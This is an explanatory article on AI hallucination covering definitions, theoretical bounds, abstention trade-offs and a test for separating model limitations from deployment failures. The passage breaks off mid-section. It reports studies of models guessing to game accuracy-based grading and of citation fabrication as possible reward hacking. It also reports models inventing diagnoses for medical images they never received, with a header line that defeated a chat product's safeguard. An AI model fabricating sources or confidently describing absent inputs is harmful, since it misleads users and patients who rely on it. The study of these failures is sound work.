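# AI hallucination as a limitation and a failure mode: classifying invented outputs by severity

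## What counts as an AI hallucination

An AI hallucination is content that a generative system presents as fact without support from the material it received or from facts about the world. For example, a chatbot may cite an article that does not exist, or a summary of a medical consultation may list a symptom the patient never mentioned. Most research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but systems that describe images or operate websites also produce hallucinations.

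A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on a very large body of text by having it predict the next token and adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each token it could add, and the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Further training on graded answers turns the model into an assistant, but it still writes one token at a time.

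A language model can extend a sentence without checking it against the world. Grammar, tone and the layout of a citation recur constantly in the training text, so the model reproduces them almost perfectly, but a particular fact may occur there once or never. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The paper also shows mathematically why training on error-free text would still leave errors of this kind.

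Developers can attach a search engine to the model or train it to decline, and both help, but the model still differs from older software. As *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains, a database returns nothing when no record matches, while a language model still returns something. *LAAF* acknowledges that assistants do hedge and refuse, but the tone of an answer doesn't reliably show whether anything supports it.

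### Three definitions

The "or" in the opening definition covers a disagreement among researchers about what to compare outputs with, and the meaning of "hallucination" has changed accordingly. According to Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023), computer scientists working on image generation in the 1980s saw hallucinations as a research opportunity. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes the word's later use in machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In automatic summarisation it came to mean any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one. Many questions to a chatbot come with no document, and as language models spread, writers began to apply the word to any fluent statement that is wrong about the world.

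*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third comparison, with the model's training data. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or with the training data, and treats falsity as a separate problem. Its examples include outputs that count as hallucinations under one definition but not another.

| Situation and output | Unsupported by the source? | Contrary to fact? | Not grounded in training data? |
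|---|---|---|---|
| A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". | Yes | No | No, if the training text covers the Games |
| The training text ends in September 2023. In late 2024 the model gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. | No source | Yes | No |
| With no document, the model gives Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, as the latest host. | No source | Yes | Yes |
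| The user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its collection. | No source | Yes | Yes |

The Storyhouse answer is also a fabrication, which is a hallucination of something that doesn't exist, such as an invented source, person or event.

Bang and colleagues separate falsity from hallucination because the two problems need different remedies. Abstention, where the model declines to answer, removes invented content but adds no knowledge, while giving the model access to current documents does add knowledge. This separation is useful to developers but close to unusable for somebody who has to judge an output at work, because that person cannot inspect the training text. NIST, the US standards body, notes in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, and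 even Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia is in the training data of the models they test. A patient given outdated drug advice is also no better off because the advice matched what the model learned. People judging outputs in use therefore have to check them against the source and the facts of the world.

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source, and factuality is agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a document wrongly lists 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is factual because 1998 is correct, but unfaithful because it contradicts the document.

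A second pair of terms describes how an output departs from its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. The same summary might, for example, give a price per dose that the article never mentions. Bang and colleagues depart from these older meanings. They use "intrinsic" for anything the input fails to support, including the invented price, and "extrinsic" for anything inconsistent with the training data. Anyone comparing two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" should check which definition each team used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align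 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes more generally that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

Liu and colleagues try to combine all of this in one scheme. Before calling an output a hallucination, one must specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). These choices determine a truth function T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown. An output y, produced in response to an input x, is a hallucination exactly when at least one claim c in its set of claims C(y) has T(x, c) = false.

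In their opening example, a user supplies the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. If the conflict policy puts the passage first, the answer contradicts the reference and counts as a hallucination. If the policy puts the real world first, the same answer is correct. Stating the policy therefore settles whether the answer is a hallucination, and in most professional tasks the policy is easy to state. For example, a summary must match the document, and a legal citation must match the court records.

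The scheme counts only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones, which suits benchmarks better than practical work. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital, and the model invents both a capital and a population of two million. They label the capital false and the population unknown. But if a clinical note includes a dose that nobody mentioned in the consultation, the clinician has the same problem whether the dose is demonstrably wrong or just unsupported. The broader test, lack of support, is safer there, but it requires more care because an unsupported claim may turn out to be true.

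### Borderline cases

Even when the reference is settled, some sentences are hard to label as either hallucinated or not. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter complains that nearly all academic work assumes a yes-or-no label, and he collects counterexamples from studies of real systems.

A computer-written basketball report said: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Every word is true, yet most readers will believe that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue. This seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on the reader, and a fan who knows the rosters is not misled. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*,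 raise a related complaint that the standard categories classify the text and leave out how a person interprets it. A workable compromise is to write down the claim an ordinary reader would infer ("Thomas played for the Grizzlies") and check that.

Readers can also disagree about whether a sentence is a hallucination because a word is ambiguous. Some readers of another report counted "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" as a hallucination and others did not, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. The facts were not in dispute. A checker can work out the scores under both readings, and if the sentence is true under one normal reading, it is better described as "ambiguous" than "invented".

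A subjective claim may have no fixed truth value to check. Reiter asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". It may be for a visitor with a car, but it is not for one on foot. A checker can verify the distance, but no source will settle whether it counts as close. If the system had the distance and the guide was for walkers, "close" is misleading in the same way as the basketball sentence. Otherwise, calling the attraction close is perhaps a poor opinion, but still an opinion.

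Self-contradictions are easier to spot, but the specific error is harder to identify. A consultation summary contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". At least one must be false, but a checker can't tell which from the summary alone. The recording would show what the speakers said. It might even show that the patient said both, in which case the summary is faithful and the error was in the conversation.

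Generated texts often contain statements that probably follow from the source without being certain, and Reiter leaves open whether these are hallucinations. A reader's comment under Reiter's post gives the example of a summary that adds that a patient with diabetes depends on insulin. This follows if the source mentions type 1 diabetes, because of what the disease is, but not if it mentions type 2, which many people manage without insulin. The test is therefore whether the source and settled knowledge together guarantee the claim, and applying it takes someone who knows the subject. Liu and colleagues also insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and a summary that says the patient "may depend on insulin" asserts much less than one without the "may".

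### Neighbouring problems

Omissions differ from hallucinations because they add nothing to the text. Cossio blurs this boundary by counting the omission of crucial details as intrinsic hallucination when it makes the account of the source inaccurate. A clearer test is what the remaining text leads a reader to believe. A discharge summary that leaves out a patient's hay fever is incomplete. A summary that lists a blood thinner without saying that the doctor stopped it yesterday falsely implies that the patient still takes the drug, so it belongs in the same category as the basketball sentence.

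Fiction that a user requests does not count as hallucination, because nobody presents it as fact. A user who asks for a short story wants invented people in it, and NIST notes that users may also want non-factual images, audio and video.

On the usual philosophical account, a liar states something he believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is contested, and the text of an answer cannot resolve the question. But a person can check whether a cited article exists without resolving it.

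An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can act wrongly without hallucinating. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". This is a hallucination because the agent's output implies a button that does not exist. If the output had described the page correctly and the agent had then clicked "Cancel", the fault would lie in the planning. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases where training has rewarded confident answers regardless of the model's uncertainty. Their formal definition does not really allow this, because it depends only on the claims in the output, so a confident guess that is false still meets it.

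### The dispute over the name

Critics have objected to the word "hallucination" for years because it means perceiving something that isn't there, and language models don't perceive anything. They do not agree on a replacement. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, adds that the metaphor makes a technical flaw sound mysterious and excuses developers by treating the error as the machine's own.

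NIST prefers "confabulation", which it defines as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements in the same conversation. In a footnote, NIST records the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. That objection largely applies to "confabulation" too, since it is a clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false accounts and no intent to deceive. Requiring confidence is also awkward, because a hedged invention can mislead too. Chaturvedi and colleagues explicitly do not require confident delivery in their definition.

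The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that developers build language models to produce convincing text, and that the process is the same whether or not the text is true. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model normally tries to report the facts and occasionally breaks down. In their *Scientific American* article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they accept that a model is therefore bullshitting "even when it says true things".

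Calling every output bullshit is a forceful warning against trusting fluent text, but it fails as a label for sorting outputs. It covers real and invented citations equally, and a person checking a document needs a word for the invented ones. The claim that models are indifferent to truth may also be too sweeping. Müller and colleagues, who take the critique seriously, cite evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with an index and reports that training on human ratings made bullshit significantly worse. If training can change the score, indifference comes in degrees, which is hard to reconcile with a word that applies to every output.

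Others defend the metaphor or at least tolerate it. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan consider "bullshit" just as anthropomorphic as the term it would replace, and find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three metaphors in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* because they think none helps people understand chatbot errors. In a survey cited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication", which is not a consensus, and the paper itself keeps "hallucination" as the cover term, with confabulation as a subtype. Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to ban a word so many people already use. They are probably right, and the word does little harm if the writer states what the output is being checked against and does not treat the metaphor as an explanation.

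### The vocabulary of risk

Hallucinations differ in how much they matter and who should have prevented them. An inherent limitation is a property of a model that produces some errors however well people deploy it. A failure mode is a particular way a system in use can go wrong. Suppose a company uses a model to write minutes from recordings of its meetings. The model's tendency to fill in words where the recording is unclear is a limitation. Assigning a task to someone who never accepted it is a failure mode, and it is specific enough that someone can check the minutes for it. If the company sends the minutes to clients unread and a client relies on the false assignment, that is a deployment failure, which means harm or exposure to harm that arises because people set up, checked or used a system badly for its task.

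NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. For hallucinations, the size of the consequences is the severity, or how bad the result is if someone believes the invented content and acts on it. In Reiter's example, a consultation summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while one that wrongly says the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Likelihood is how often a given kind of invented output occurs per stated unit, such as a sentence or a document.

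Engineers usually consider detection as well as severity and frequency. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out what each failure would cause. The team then rates every failure mode for its severity, how often it occurs and how likely the existing checks are to catch it in time. For an invented output, the last rating concerns the escape probability, the chance that it passes every check and reaches someone who acts on it. A made-up web address and a made-up remark in meeting minutes may be equally common, but anyone can click on the address, and the remark will probably survive unless someone who attended the meeting reads the minutes.

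## Why models invent, and what training cannot remove

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang posted in September 2025, gives the fullest explanation of why a model trained on error-free text would still hallucinate. They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, creates a pressure towards errors, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

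### Why writing is harder than checking

The proof divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. An error is any text with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. A base model, one fresh from pretraining, gives every text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors.

A model could avoid errors under these conditions by always writing "I don't know", or by reciting a random training document. Neither would achieve the goal of pretraining, which is to match the whole range of the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that matching it well leads to errors, which they did by comparing writing with an easier task.

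They call the easier task Is-It-Valid. A judge receives a text and decides whether it is valid. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random, each as likely as any other. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem relates the model's error rate as a writer to its misclassification rate as a judge:

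error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts and δ (delta) measures miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Half of the test is valid training text, and the other half is split equally among the |E| errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts a text only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so any error it wrongly accepts is more than twice as common in the model's output as in the test. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model's output falls below the threshold about as often as the training text does, so about 30% of its output is below the threshold too. Valid texts account for very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each one below the threshold has a low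 probability. The rest must be errors, which again make up about twice the judge's 15%.

The term |V|/|E| allows for the valid texts in that 30%. It is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For a true-or-false question, the term is so large that the bound becomes useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

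The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster meets a similar standard if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains, even if individual forecasts are poor. Even a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

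Pretraining tends to make δ small because it penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the penalty, so training would not normally settle there. But the bound depends on δ being small, so it may not constrain a model with a large δ. Later training can disturb calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training on graded answers) and less so afterwards. This is why the paper calls hallucinations inevitable "only for base models".

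### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a judge can learn, so the bound allows a base model to spell well. Birthdays follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by giving each question a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Nobody can work out such a birthday if the training text never gives it.

The singleton rate, sr, provides an estimate of how many such facts are missing. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about 20% of further birthdays will belong to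 people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated base model gives dates about as often as its training text does, and a date chosen without information is wrong 364 times in 365, so the model's error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the term with N accounts for chance variation in a finite sample. With perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the corrections remove about two percentage points and leave a minimum of 18%. With one million examples, they remove more than 12 points, and the minimum drops below 8%. The round figure of 20% therefore holds only for a very large training set.

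The singleton rate counts mentions, not people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears a thousand times adds a thousand to the denominator. The error rate is an average that assumes each question is as common in use as it was in training, so a user who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors. For that average, the bound is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate. They add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship between the two rates.

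A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Country capitals appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter-counting errors have a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

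The singleton argument also concerns facts a model must recall from training. It has little bearing on summaries of a document the user has supplied, because the facts are on the page. Models make errors in those summaries too, but the birthday theorem does not explain them.

### How grading rewards guessing

Training after the base stage could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think the way tests are scored discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and abstaining has none, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions give an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 and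 a fair reply with some hallucinations 5 or 6.

Whether scoring penalizes wrong answers affects which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

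A larger penalty changes when it pays to answer. Let p be the chance that the model is right and L the number of points it loses for a wrong answer. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants the model to answer only above some confidence t can set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

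| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The September 2025 version misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct value.

School examiners have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that the model can adjust its caution to the harm a wrong answer would do. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Abstaining had therefore put it behind o4-mini on the ordinary test, but most of its low score came from lack of knowledge, since it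 answered 76.7% of the questions wrongly when told to guess. They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to everyday use.

The calculation proves that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not that scoring causes most of the hallucinations people see. Critics have disputed that further step. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) contends that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer because it only computes the next token, so incentives affect the style of the text but not the need to generate it. Models do only compute the next token, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable, as the very different abstention rates of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggest.

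*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) tested more directly whether models fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced. The study put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

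These results fit the incentive account, but Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, and it did not. The study's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, so they may fabricate more because they are complying with requests for sources they don't have. Settling the matter would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Even so, a rise of more than 50 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining alone determines how much a model fabricates.

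### The dispute over inevitability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training method could ever remove hallucinations. It assumes a truth function that gives one correct output for every input, and counts any output that differs from it as a hallucination. The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

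The argument starts with a list of all the models in some family, in every state of training, and a list of all possible questions. The table below shows the first few entries for an imaginary family.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, by construction | no | no | yes |

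The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, whatever its design or training data. If answers can be longer than yes or no, the true answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, which makes infinitely many errors. The same argument applies to a single model, so for every computable model there is some truth function on which it errs infinitely often.

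The weak point in Xu and colleagues' proof is how they define the truth. They list the models first, then construct a truth to contradict them. This shows that every model fails in some possible world, but it is weak evidence about the questions people actually ask. They reply that their formal world is part of the real one. They also restrict the theorem to models that learn only from input-output examples, and accept that it doesn't apply once a model receives outside knowledge, for example from a database.

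Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend the strong reading with a less artificial example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could correct those cases with a lookup table and have a perfect method, but Turing proved in 1936 that no such method can exist. Any model that must answer yes or no is therefore wrong about infinitely many programs. This is a real limit, since programmers do ask whether their loops will finish, but we can't infer from it how often a model will be wrong about ordinary programs. The paper's separate proof that the diagonal argument yields infinitely many errors contains a slip, since the index it uses contradicts each model only once, but Xu and colleagues' version works.

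*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal result and strengthens it, with a single truth function on which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If a lottery draws 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time, and so on, infinitely many of its numbers are 20 or higher, yet the chance of drawing one of them is about one in a million.

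One proof shows that, for any truth function and any distribution of questions, some training method can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, given enough good data. The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. This works because very long questions are rare and, with enough data, nearly every short question will already have appeared.

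The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues requires an impractical amount of data, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters. They acknowledge this and show that no method can do much better without stronger assumptions about language. The theorem also assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. It shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why real models hallucinate, but it doesn't provide a practical way to prevent hallucinations.

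This is consistent with the singleton bound, because with so much data hardly any question would still appear just once. It is also consistent with a seemingly more pessimistic result from Das and Srivastava (2026), who asked in *Innovation* whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not prevent this once a model innovates. The Rote Memorizer avoids hallucinating because it never gives a new answer.

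Das and Srivastava assume, however, that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for addition, because a model that has learned the rules can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Their result therefore applies much more to arbitrary facts than to reasoning.

### What abstention changes, and what it costs

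In its web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The paper describes a system that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, as long as the database was correct.

Xu and colleagues had already considered abstention. They argue that a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, the diagonal argument applies to that answer, and the model hallucinates "in some formal world". This matters little in practice, because that world need not be the real one. A calculator gives correct answers to sums that nobody has entered before, even though one can define a world in which those answers are wrong.

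A better version of the objection concerns how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies a classical theorem to this question. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. No computer program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. If one could, its "yes" answers would form a computable set that separated the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no such set exists. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory does settle.

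Imamura presents this as a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering questions, and stresses that it gives no estimate of real error rates. The trade-off does not arise in arithmetic with addition alone, where a method can determine whether any statement is true. However, Xu and colleagues point out that the time required grows so fast that no existing model could always carry out that method.

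"Inevitable" is therefore too strong for systems that can abstain. The inherent limitation is that no system can answer every question without error, and for most professional tasks the theorems do not establish the balance between unanswered questions and wrong answers. Measurements give a better idea. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method of abstaining on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and compared its two answers. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the percentage of questions in each category without and with this check. The wrong and unanswered shares are calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

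| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some of each model's correct answers, roughly one for every two to four errors. That is a good trade wherever a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good. But three of the four models declined nearly half the questions, and the operator would have to pay for two answers and a comparison each time. Some errors survived because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

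To abstain better, a model has to recognise its own uncertainty, which need not require a larger model. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The four models in the experiment did this badly. Kalai and colleagues told them that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. On that penalty scale, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

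Developers also have a commercial reason to keep models from abstaining too often. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred a confident false answer to an admission that the system did not know.

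## Deciding whether a case is a model limitation or a deployment failure

An invented output can involve both a model limitation and a deployment failure, because the first term describes a model and the second describes a system in use. People who investigate these outputs often ask which of the two was at fault, as though only one could be.

A model limitation can occur without a deployment failure, and vice versa. If a model invents a book title and a librarian strikes it out before anyone relies on it, the model has shown a limitation but the deployment has worked. When a company's chatbot repeats a refund policy that an employee typed in wrongly, the deployment has failed even though the model invented nothing. Serious cases often involve both. The inevitability theorems are of little help in classifying a case, because a proof that some errors will always occur doesn't explain why one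 of them reached a patient.

### Five tests

The five tests below are a synthesis, not an established standard. They work best in this order.

1. Was the right information available to the system? What counts is the input the model received, not what the organisation had on file. If a document never arrived, part of the cause lies outside the model.
2. Does the error recur with a sound setup? The investigator repeats the request with complete input and clear instructions. An error that keeps coming back points to a limitation, and one that disappears points to the setup.
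3. Was the error foreseeable for this task? The operator need not have predicted the exact sentence, only the kind of error, from what people in the field knew at the time.
4. Was there a check suited to the stakes? The check must be able to catch this kind of error, and the person doing it needs the source, enough time and the power to reject the output.
5. Was the output presented with more authority than it had? Unreviewed text under a professional letterhead invites more trust than the same text marked as a draft.

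The tests on information and recurrence concern the cause, and the other three concern what people did about a risk they could have known about. A case can therefore be a limitation, a deployment failure, both or neither.

Repeating a request may not reproduce an error. If the error appears in 5% of answers, ten reruns will all be free of it about 60% of the time. Providers also update models after release, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, so a rerun some months later may test a different system.

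The evidence is also spread among several parties. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' scheme, the model's provider is accountable through its evaluation reports, the application's developer through logs of what the system retrieved, the deploying organisation through its audit trails, and the professional through a record of review. An investigator who asks only the provider will learn nothing about the checks. The review also found that writers on AI often recommend human oversight without specifying who should review the output, what evidence they should use, and what authority they have to overrule it.

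### An image that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer questions about images they were not given. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 described clear lungs in a chest X-ray and Gemini 3 Pro located a stroke in a brain scan, though neither had received an image.

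Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the input itself, and its answer may be correct. A mirage still meets the definition of a hallucination as unsupported content. For example, a report on a nonexistent X-ray has no support even if the patient's lungs are clear.

Suppose a clinic's software loses a patient's photograph during upload and the model describes a mole anyway. The software is part of the cause because it lost the photograph. But the model could have asked for it, and every model tested tended to carry on without an image, even with no leading instructions, so that tendency is a limitation. Instructions that look sensible can make it worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

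The models also acknowledged a missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than when other software called them through a programming interface. This suggests that the chat products have some protection, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" defeated it. Software that adds such a line automatically, even when an upload has failed, would therefore create the worst conditions for invented answers. The researchers used the same kind of line to ask Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. The answers leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

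Failed uploads are an ordinary software fault, and since the study appeared, operators of medical image tools have had little excuse for not foreseeing that a model may invent a report when the image is missing. A few lines of code can confirm that an image has arrived before the model receives the question, so leaving this minimum check out of a medical tool is a deployment failure. The failure is more serious under the authority test because the invented reports follow the usual radiology format and express no doubt.

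A companion study by the same group used a more thorough check. A supervising program compared each model's answer with its answers to reworded questions and its answers without the image, looking for answers that barely changed. In a system of heart-imaging models, the check cut the system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy. The individual models still produced mirages, so the limitation remained, but the system no longer passed them on.

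### A refund policy of unknown origin

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) include Air Canada's chatbot among their examples of hallucination, as many writers do. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated.

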